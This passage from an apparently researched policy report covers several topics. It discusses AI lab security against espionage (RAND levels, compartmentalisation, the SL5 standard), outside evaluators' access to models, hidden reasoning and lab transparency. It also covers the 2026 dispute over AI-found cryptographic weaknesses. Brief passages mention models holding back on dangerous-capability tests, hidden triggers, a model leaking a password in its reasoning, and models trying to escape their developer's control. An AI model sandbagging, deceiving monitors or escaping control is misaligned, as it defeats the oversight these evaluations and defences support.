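| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

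The budgets understate the difference between levels 3 and 4, because a state agency also has legal cover and can intercept communications. Insiders have far less money than a gang but start with access to the lab's secrets. RAND put insiders and gangs in the third class because stopping either takes about the same investment, although some of the measures differ.

RAND wrote that a lab at security level 4 would likely stop most standard operations by leading agencies. For level 5, it wrote only that a lab "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, so even the highest level doesn't guarantee protection. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. Only a handful of companies work at the AI frontier, so such a country could try to steal from each of them every year without making AI its top priority.

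Each security level combines several measures because an attacker needs only one open route. RAND's 2024 catalogue lists 38 routes to weights, and the 2026 report lists 44 routes to methods.

### How RAND made its ratings

For the weights report, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and the others included government security staff, security specialists from other industries and former employees of AI labs. RAND included an attack route if it found evidence that someone had used it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to appear soon. It also included a few advanced routes because several experts said states had used them in cases that never became public.

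The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, and RAND showed them its draft scores for correction. RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong, and most commented on only a minority of the routes. An expert who did not comment on a score may have agreed with it or had no opinion. The published scores are rounded averages.

The ratings for methods come from the 20 specialists described in the first section. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten answered in writing. They gave yes-or-no answers on whether an attacker could use a route and whether a measure would help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the answers to a five-point scale and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find levels that were too weak or unnecessarily strict. They also interviewed eight experts for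 45 minutes each.

A middling score from yes-or-no answers can mean that half the experts thought an attack route easy and half thought it impossible. Some subjects had few specialists, with only one each on supply chains and radio-based attacks. The scale shows what informed people expect to work, because RAND did not test the levels by hiring people to break into labs.

These judgements deserve more trust for the lower security levels than for the higher ones. The experts largely agreed on the measures for levels 1 and 2, which are mostly ordinary good practice. But they disagreed about expensive physical defences such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Experts from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether these were necessary or worth the money, while those from intelligence work mostly thought them essential against a state. The intelligence experts may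 have known of real cases, or they may have been used to working in buildings that had them.

The scale can therefore show that a lab is far from safe against attack by a state, but it is less reliable for fine distinctions, such as whether a lab is at level 3 or slightly below it.

### Why methods need a different defence

Methods leak more easily than weights, as the first section explained, and are much harder to confine to one place. A developer can keep the weights on a few servers and let staff send questions to the model. RAND's second security level for weights already rules out copies on laptops. The same rule for methods would stop most of the work, because researchers need to read and change the code and discuss the ideas behind it.

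Size makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose that a model's weights take up 5 terabytes, and that the developer limits the connection out of its servers to 100 kilobytes per second. Copying the weights over that connection would take

5,000,000,000,000 / 100,000 = 50,000,000 seconds

or about 19 months. A 30-kilobyte description of a training method would get through in less than a third of a second. An employee who had read the description could also carry it out of the building without using the connection at all.

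Six of the 44 routes to methods are new, mainly because people can pass on a method in conversation or read it from a screen. Former employees are a separate route. A lab's AI coding assistant that can read all of the company's code might also reveal one team's secrets to another.

A developer may protect its weights and its methods at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. But the levels for methods build on those for weights, since a thief can learn some methods from the weights.

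### Why RAND puts compartmentalisation first

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting methods. A developer can't fully secure every laptop and conversation, but it can reduce how many places hold a secret and how many people know all of it. General Groves applied the same idea to the atomic bomb project.

If a lab has ten valuable methods and lets all 200 of its researchers read everything, one spy can take all ten. If it divides the researchers into ten groups with one method each, a spy gets one method, and a rival would need ten spies to get them all. Limiting access matters because labs have trouble recognising spies. Even level 4 relies mainly on limiting what a planted employee can reach, and level 5 adds government-style checks that may still miss one.

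The rules become stricter with each level:

- Level 2: Teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- Level 3: The company defines its compartments, keeps a list of who may enter each one and monitors what passes between them.
- Level 4: Each compartment has its own encryption, and the computers' operating systems enforce the boundaries, so that even an administrator in one compartment can't read another's files.
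- Level 5: Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the company buys equipment for different compartments through separate suppliers.

Compartmentalisation suits AI research badly, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. For example, a person who improves the training data may need to know how the network works. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret American government programmes would reduce AI labs' productivity by a prohibitive amount. Thiergart supports strong security and co-leads a group that wants labs to reach level 5.

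Nobody has measured the loss from compartmentalizing AI research, and Szilard's and Feynman's recollections of the atomic bomb project are weak evidence. The loss might be smaller in an AI lab if researchers in separate compartments could still use one another's finished tools without knowing how they work.

### What levels 3, 4 and 5 ask of a lab

The table summarises the main measures in the 2026 report. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

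| Level | Computers and buildings | Hiring and supervision | Travel and talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No personal devices or removable drives for AI research; labels on sensitive files; limits on copying and screenshots | Screening of new hires; spot checks; software that looks for unusual behaviour | Separate confidentiality agreements for each compartment |
| 4 | No internet connection for sensitive work; no wireless networks; soundproof and shielded rooms | Two people present for the most sensitive work; compulsory holidays; checks on leaving secure rooms | Strict rules on foreign travel; duty to report relationships; review of publications and social media posts |
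| 5 | All sensitive work in isolated, specially built sites | Government clearance or an equivalent check | No remote work; further limits on travel; possibly living quarters on site |

At level 3, researchers would notice the rules, but the company would still be recognisable to them. Defence contractors and other regulated businesses already accept similar measures. The main loss is convenience, because people can't use their own laptops or move files freely. Managers must also decide which documents are sensitive and who may see them.

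Level 4 would change daily work much more. Researchers couldn't look things up online while working on a sensitive project, and could work remotely only from approved places. The company would have to ban AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers, though this would affect a frontier developer less than other companies because it can run its own model inside the isolated network. Compulsory holidays are meant to reveal wrongdoing that a person can hide only while at work.

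The rules on travel and publication would be unusual in a field where researchers are used to presenting their work at conferences. A lab that adopted them alone might lose staff to competitors. Thiergart also noted that a very high proportion of technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, and that some of them would be hard to replace. She considered the government's clearance process too slow for the industry. Companies might solve part of the problem by moving engineers to a secure site next to a remote data centre, but few would agree to live there.

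At level 5, security takes priority over keeping systems running, so staff may not break the isolation rules even to repair a critical system sooner. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

The report does not estimate how much money or research time any security level would take. Experts differed in whether they stressed the need for strong security or its expense, but they generally accepted both. They disagreed about whether a particular company's methods were valuable enough to justify the expense.

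A lab has to make that decision before it has a secret worth protecting at the highest levels, because secure buildings, staff screening and supplier checks can take years to set up. The 2026 report advises companies that might need level 4 or 5 protection to start on these early, even though they may never use them.

### Where the labs stand

The Washington Times (2024) described protection against espionage at some leading AI labs as "pitiful". It reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, covered a later study that had circulated in the Trump White House and concluded that all the large new American AI data centres were vulnerable.

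In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs had almost completed RAND's level 2 and were working towards level 3, that some were much weaker, and that the most advanced might have begun on parts of level 4. She added that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their own laptops, which level 2 forbids. Google's statement that its protection of Gemini 2.5 was in line with level 2 is consistent with her estimate.

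*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), published in the Financial Times on 4 December 2026, gives a newer assessment. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 for their weights. Brianna Rosen, who has examined how both companies protect themselves and used to work for the National Security Council, said that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that defending against a state like China required much more.

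Rosen said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, as Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. These measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist help with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

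Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, but an outsider can miss weaknesses as well as defences, so access might have produced a lower rating. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Anthropic's own account is similar. Faisal writes that in an August 2026 risk report, the company conceded that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. The concession covers every flagship model it has sold since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. RAND's third level should stop gangs and insiders, including senior researchers, so Anthropic's exclusion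 of sophisticated insiders is consistent with a rating just below level 3.

Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets this standard and that it is investing heavily to reach it. Its admission that it fell short is strong evidence, since companies rarely exaggerate their own weaknesses. Its claim about competitors is less reliable, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and the claim makes its own shortfall look normal.

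The admission also shows what voluntary security commitments can leave out. Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that match a model's capabilities to the protections the company promises. A company that writes its own framework chooses which attackers the promise covers, so it can keep a commitment to stop criminals while remaining vulnerable to a state. RAND wanted its scale to help by giving officials and companies a common way to discuss how much protection a set of measures provides.

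If the 2025 and 2026 estimates are both right, the leading labs advanced by less than one level in about a year and a half, though the pace is uncertain because different people made the two estimates. The companies have at least begun to hire people who know how spies work. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, wrote in November that OpenAI had reportedly recruited from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, said that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

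The labs must now also protect discoveries in cryptography. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Such findings are more like methods than weights, since a written explanation may be short enough for one person to carry. Protecting a model's weights at level 3, or even level 5, would not by itself keep that explanation secret.

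### The first standard for level 5

RAND's benchmarks describe what a secure lab might look like, but not in enough detail for engineers to build one. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner, is trying to supply that detail. It began in March 2025 and had about 40 members that May. By March 2026 its technical group had about 100, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators.

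Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, that month as a set of additions to an existing US government catalogue of security measures. They want labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

The contributors included the senior security officers of OpenAI and Anthropic, former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. According to the document, being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement, so the list is not evidence that any company has committed to level 5.

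The standard is meant mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. According to the draft, a model at that stage is worth more to its developer for research than for sale. A state would then have a stronger reason to steal the model, and the developer would lose less by cutting it off from the internet. OpenAI had announced that it expected to have automated researchers by 2028.

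The design centers on a network with no outside connection, where the lab would do its most sensitive work. Within that network, the protected weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of computers that run only software the lab has tested and approved. Researchers could not write and run code directly inside an enclave, but they could experiment more freely on the rest of the network.

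The standard also uses hardware instead of software to limit how quickly data can leave an enclave. As calculated above, a low enough limit protects weights because copying them takes longer than they stay valuable, even if nobody notices the theft. But the limit also restricts the model's output. At four bytes per token, a limit of 100 kilobytes per second allows about 25,000 tokens per second, enough for 500 copies of a model that each write 50 tokens per second. This might be too few for a lab that wants AI to do most of its research.

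To make the limit less restrictive, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the lab remove the model's reasoning before sending out an answer, or let the model write only the plan for an experiment and leave the rest to weaker models outside the enclave. If the outputs a lab needs are not much smaller than the model, the limit does not work and the lab needs another defence.

A few other requirements would be hard to meet:

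- Location: Each enclave must be in one facility, with no direct network connection to any other enclave. Large transfers between them would travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.
- Chips: AI chips need built-in features that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Chipmakers must add these during the design, and current commercial chips have gaps.
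- Buildings: Secure rooms would have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and usually no windows. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.
- Staff: Everybody would complete a disclosure form similar to the one for US government clearances. The company would screen the people with the most sensitive jobs again every 13 months and restrict what they do after they leave.

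The restrictions on former staff could be hard to enforce. If they barred people from joining competitors, they might fail in California, where courts have been unwilling to let employers block such moves. The standard doesn't specify the restrictions and leaves the details to a separate document.

The draft also leaves three important problems unresolved. A private company may be unable to vet staff well enough without access to government records. There is no reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has altered to corrupt a model. Long-distance connections between sites may not be safe from a state, even if the traffic passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. The discoveries that the NSA warned about in December may make this last problem more urgent, though their details remain secret.

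The enclaves protect weights much better than methods. The disconnected network, secure rooms and staff checks would help protect methods too, but researchers would still have to know the methods. Thiergart and colleagues note that a lab needs a broader set of building requirements if it also wants to protect its methods or prevent sabotage.

The design also conflicts with the way labs make money. RAND pointed out in 2024 that commercial models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. In May 2025, Thiergart listed as an unsolved problem whether a lab could let anyone at all use a model at level 5. If it couldn't, a lab that moved its best model to level 5 would have to stop selling it.

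Level 5 would also protect against sabotage. Thiergart expects the incentives for sabotage to rise as labs automate their research, because a rival that damages a leading model or its training data might gain a decisive advantage. This gives a lab a reason to invest in security even if China catches up and has little left to steal. According to the standard, many of the same defences should also help contain a model that tries to escape its developer's control.

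Thiergart said the industry was probably about three years late. She suggested that the government could encourage companies to move faster, for example by offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to those that reach a certain security level. Such rewards would offset some of the cost of strong security, which companies otherwise pay alone even though much of the benefit goes to the public.

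## What closure costs safety research and public scrutiny

Because of closure, people outside the companies can't examine the most capable models closely, and often don't know what the companies have built or found. Developers could solve much of this problem without publishing their weights, but so far they have done so mainly for a few outsiders they chose themselves.

### What researchers can do with the weights

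Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it produces an answer. They can change those numbers and see how the answer changes, or train the model further to bring out abilities that don't normally show. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. A customer of a closed model can only ask questions and read answers, and the developer may replace the model next month.

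Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that such "black-box" access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because it is unreliable for finding hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), to which Casper also contributed, is more detailed and distinguishes three depths of access.

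| Access | What an evaluator can do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes using a version that does not refuse | Finds obvious dangers before release |
| Grey-box | See the probability of each token, observe some activations, train the model on the evaluator's own data | Better estimates of rare behaviour, and abilities that safety training conceals |
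| White-box | See and change everything inside the model while it runs | Can uncover abilities that questions miss altogether |

Rare behaviour shows why the depth matters. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of seeing that answer at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in every 10,000 attempts. If a million customers asked the question, about a hundred of them would get that answer. A tester who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, which takes a month at 1,000 questions a day. A tester who can see token probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular answer in one run by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The result covers only that exact wording, so the tester must still work out which answers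 to look for.

Academics can do some of this work on open-weight models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, called these models a "lifeline" for academic research. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, accepted that there are valid security reasons for keeping models closed. He compared a closed model's safeguards, though imperfect, to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table.

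Since open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, academics can study abilities close to the frontier. But their results may not apply to a particular closed model, which has its own training and safeguards.

### Hidden reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show customers the raw reasoning of their models, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). They do this partly to prevent distillation, and partly because raw reasoning can show an attacker how a model decides what to refuse and can reveal private information. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites studies in which longer reasoning leaked more private information.

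When a lab hides a model's reasoning, outsiders lose a way to catch the model planning something harmful. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains that a monitor could spot unsafe intent before the model does any harm, if the model's reasoning faithfully reflects how it makes decisions. DeepSeek published R1 with its reasoning visible, and safety testers cited in *Lie to Me* (2026) found worrying passages in that reasoning even when the final answers looked harmless. If R1 had been closed, customers would have seen only the answers.

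*K2-V2* (2025) describes a test in which an open model had to guard a password and reveal it only to a user who already knew it. The model sometimes answered correctly but wrote the password in its reasoning. Hiding that reasoning would keep the password from the user, but it would also hide the flaw from researchers.

A model's reasoning can be misleading or even made up, so reading it can expose some problems but cannot prove that the model is safe. Outsiders therefore lose less when labs hide it than they would if it were a reliable record.

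A developer can show customers a summary of a model's reasoning and give the full reasoning to a few evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, the full reasoning helps evaluators tell whether a model failed a test of dangerous skills because it lacked the skill or because it held back. Some recent evaluations have included this access.

The risk of copying is small at this scale. An evaluator who read 5,000 traces of 20,000 tokens each would see 100 million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that 4 billion tokens, 40 times as many, would be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

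### Letting evaluators in

Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and builds an interface that lets approved evaluators run deeper tests.

This still carries risks. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator who learns how to bypass one company's safeguards could leak the technique. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how between them.

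Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies borrow safeguards from industries that already admit outside inspectors. These include temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator does, and rooms where people can read documents but not take them away. They think such measures would probably contain the risk, but they base this on practice in other industries, not on trials at AI labs. A foreign intelligence service might also find a small evaluation group easier to break into than the lab.

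Evaluators need time as well as access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, they can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. Companies have a reason to hurry them, because a month's delay uses up a quarter of a four-month lead.

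The code also leaves room for shallow access because it accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods without explaining what each involves. Charnock and colleagues match "best practice" with black-box access and only "more innovative" methods with white-box access. On that reading, a company could satisfy the code for many releases without letting anyone look inside the model.

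Developers mostly decide who gets access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that some outsiders have had deeper access, including the American and British government testing institutes, CAISI and AISI, and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. Access to training data, source code and companies' own test results remained very limited.

A company's permission can also lapse. Anthropic shares its Mythos model with defenders through Project Glasswing, which it expanded to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Defense One (2026), an official said that the US National Security Agency's red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through that programme. If an intelligence agency can lose access, a university is unlikely to be able to rely on it.

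There is some evidence that outside testing finds problems. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems that their own tests may have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse. The models were already on sale, so neither company had to give the other any weights or training methods, but customers had also been using the models before the tests took place.

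Most researchers will never be on a developer's list of approved researchers. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for them, a promise by companies not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. Many software companies make similar promises to people who report security flaws. Developers' efforts to stop distillation make such a promise more important, because a researcher who sends thousands of variations of one prompt looks much like someone trying to copy the model.

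### What the companies disclose

People who can't examine a model depend on what its developer publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 items they could disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

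| Group | Companies | Average score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The fall in the average score exaggerates the change in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) applied stricter criteria to several items and scored some secretive companies for the first time. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports about themselves, but in 2025 the index team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13.

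Some companies did become less open, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but a year later it no longer did. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. Training details could help a rival, but figures on use and economic effects would reveal little about how to build a model, so fear of leaks does not explain well why companies withhold them.

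No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a high score comes from ability and how much from having seen the questions.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can disclose almost everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies were consistently more open in the index than those that sell to consumers. IBM also isn't competing to build the most capable model.

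### Why secret methods cost outsiders more than secret weights

Publishing weights does not make a company open about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which were scored on their open-weight models, averaged 30, while the four closed developers in the middle group averaged about 40.

Guarding weights hinders outside research and scrutiny less than guarding methods does, provided the developer offers structured access. Evaluators need to run experiments on the weights but don't need a copy, so the developer can keep the weights under the tightest security it can manage and release only the results.

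Evaluating a company's methods leaks them to the evaluator. To judge whether a company filtered its training data properly, an evaluator must learn how the filter works, and can't unlearn it afterwards.

Partial disclosure can help, as when a company reveals what share of its data could help someone build a weapon but not where the data came from. A company can also give assurances without sharing the evidence. OpenAI assured METR that the group's findings did not contradict the company's own results, but METR could not check this.

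### Trade secrets in the transparency laws

In September 2025, bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois would have required developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Hattingh pointed out that all four bills let a company remove anything it thought it had to in order to protect its trade secrets, even if the rest no longer made sense.

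If a company invents an efficient way to test for dangerous abilities, and a competitor could copy it after hearing the basic idea, the company could lawfully remove the whole procedure from its public plan. Readers then could not judge whether the testing was any good. A company might also remove something embarrassing that only arguably counts as a trade secret, since usually only a court settles whether it does.

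California passed its bill, SB 53, later that month and kept the exemption. A company that removes something must describe and justify the omission as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years.

Hattingh proposed two changes to such laws. Companies would not be able to withhold a trade secret that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, unless publishing it would be dangerous. States would be able to see the full text and challenge what a company has removed. American rules on hazardous chemicals already work this way, and also let members of the public ask for a challenge. This suggests the procedure is workable, but AI methods attract more foreign spies than chemical recipes do, and any office that held the unedited plans of all the leading labs would become a target.

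States may find it harder to make these changes later. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and trade secrets count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the government could not publish pesticide data it had promised to keep secret, but could publish data the company submitted after the promise had ended. In 2002 a lower court protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even without such a promise, because the law had traditionally let them keep the lists secret. AI companies could make the same argument later if today's laws always let them keep their trade secrets.

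Ismael observed in 2024 that EU regulation tries to promote transparency while protecting trade secrets, and proposed global investment in open-source AI to resolve this tension. Companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher on the transparency index than non-signatories. Much of the difference came from areas such as usage policies, which reveal nothing about methods. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

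### Building advanced AI in secret

Outsiders can't examine a model they don't know exists, and companies may hold finished models back for longer once those models are more valuable for research than for sale.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against developing AGI in secret in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expected that a company which had automated its own research might tell only a small group about its progress. Fewer experts would then be looking for signs that the AI was pursuing the wrong goals. That group would also control an extremely powerful technology, and few others could object.

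The danger depends on how much AI speeds up research inside the company. If AI made research five times as fast, a model four months from release would be ahead of anything outsiders had tested by 20 months of progress at today's pace. Evaluations just before release, the main form of outside testing now, would come too late to affect how the company had already used the model internally.

Critics of this argument doubt that such a project could stay secret. Satellites can photograph the data centres, investors want to see products, and hundreds of employees would know. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out too, leaving only the public unaware.

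But a project that relied on AI for most of its work would need fewer people, and the company could monitor its AI systems far more closely than its staff. An employee who raised the alarm might also struggle to convince anyone, because people are used to exaggerated claims about AI. Documents would be more convincing, but taking them could break the law.

Events in 2026 give both sides some support. Leading labs told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the matter had been developing in private since the summer. The secret held for months, but it was in the newspapers by early December.

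Another objection is that openness would help the wrong people. Aschenbrenner wanted the labs locked down because he expected China to steal whatever they left exposed. But Kokotajlo's proposals don't require companies to publish their methods. In a 2024 TIME article with the policy analyst Dean Ball, he asked companies to tell the public when a model reached an important new capability, explain why they thought the model was safe, and protect whistleblowers.

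These reports would give a thief little to work with, but could make rivals race harder. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, so the leader should keep quiet about the capabilities Kokotajlo wants it to announce. One compromise is to tell a government but not the public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and exempts those summaries from public records requests.

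The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not if they go to a journalist.

The US government is already supervising unreleased models, mostly out of public view. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described as the first such request to an American AI company. VandeHei reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration had rejected or pulled back several, and that this was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

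Such supervision may prevent harm, and the NSA has expertise that few other agencies can match. But outsiders cannot check which standards officials apply, or whether they treat competing companies alike. Companies can disclose such limits without revealing much. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

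### The dispute over cryptography

In 2026 the labs published some of their discoveries about encryption and withheld others. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. They also used it to find a better attack on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES.

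Outsiders could check these results. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explained that the HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it works. A small speed-up like the one for AES is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but experts must still check that it proves the right statement.

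Willison (2026) quoted an argument that now is the best time for the public to be able to find flaws in cryptographic schemes, because the world is moving to post-quantum ones and people can trust those that survive this scrutiny.

The labs treated a later discovery differently. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

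Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they also haven't said whether the findings merely weaken a mathematical assumption or break something completely. People online filled the gap with rumours that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed.

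The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters then reported that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI had paused too. The joint statement did not mention a pause.

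The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking research and give the agency a first look at important findings, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026).

The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that people trust modern cryptography because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she also has a commercial interest in the field.

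The case for withholding the details is strong in the short term. A software company can often fix a bug in days, but replacing the encryption in banks, phones and government systems takes years. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what they found, don't expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption until the first half of 2027.

The secret may not last that long. Two companies reached it separately, which suggests others can too. If a third group needed a year on average to find the same weaknesses, the chance that it still hadn't found them after two years would be about 14%. If the group could also steal them, and theft alone would take a year on average, the chance that it still didn't have them would fall to about 2%. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work. The labs' security is not good enough to rule that out.

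Weak security is also the best argument for the pause, because nobody can steal research that a lab has not done. But a pause does not stop another country's researchers from making the discovery themselves, and it leaves defenders with less warning if they do.

Outsiders can prepare without the details of the attack, since the government has already advised everyone to move to the post-quantum standards. It would help them to know which systems to replace first, but naming those systems would also tell attackers where to look.

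The NSA reportedly wants a first look, but it could gain from keeping some weaknesses secret, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American communications. Goldwasser welcomed coordination between the labs and security agencies, but wanted it to include the wider community of cryptographers. Outside cryptographers could press for a date by which the labs must publish, and could check afterwards whether the findings were serious enough to justify the secrecy.

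## How much security makes closure worth its costs

Closure is worthwhile when the lead it protects is worth more than the outside scrutiny it prevents. Security lengthens the lead by making theft rarer, but it also slows the lab down, and it can't stop rivals from making the same discoveries. The calculations below illustrate how these effects combine. They use mostly invented numbers, as does the formula for the expected lead that they build on.

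### The break-even point

Comparing a lead with lost scrutiny requires measuring both in months. Suppose, as in Bostrom's example, that a lab needs six months to learn how to control a new system. If it published everything, outside researchers might help it finish in three. Closure would then delay the lab by three months, so it is worthwhile only if it adds more than three months of lead. Call this delay S.

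The expected lead is 1 / (r + h), where r is the rival's monthly chance of catching up by its own work and h its monthly chance of stealing the secret. If publication would leave no lead at all, closure pays when

1 / (r + h) > S, or equivalently h < 1/S − r

If a rival would take six months on average to catch up alone, r is 1/6 per month. If S is three months, the theft rate must stay below 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 per month, or one theft every six months. If S is five months, the limit is 1/30 per month, or one theft every 30 months. The table gives these break-even points and those for a secret that is much harder to rediscover.

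| Cost of lost scrutiny (S) | Rival catches up alone in 6 months | Rival catches up alone in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | One theft every 6 months | One theft every 3.4 months |
| 5 months | One theft every 30 months | One theft every 6.3 months |
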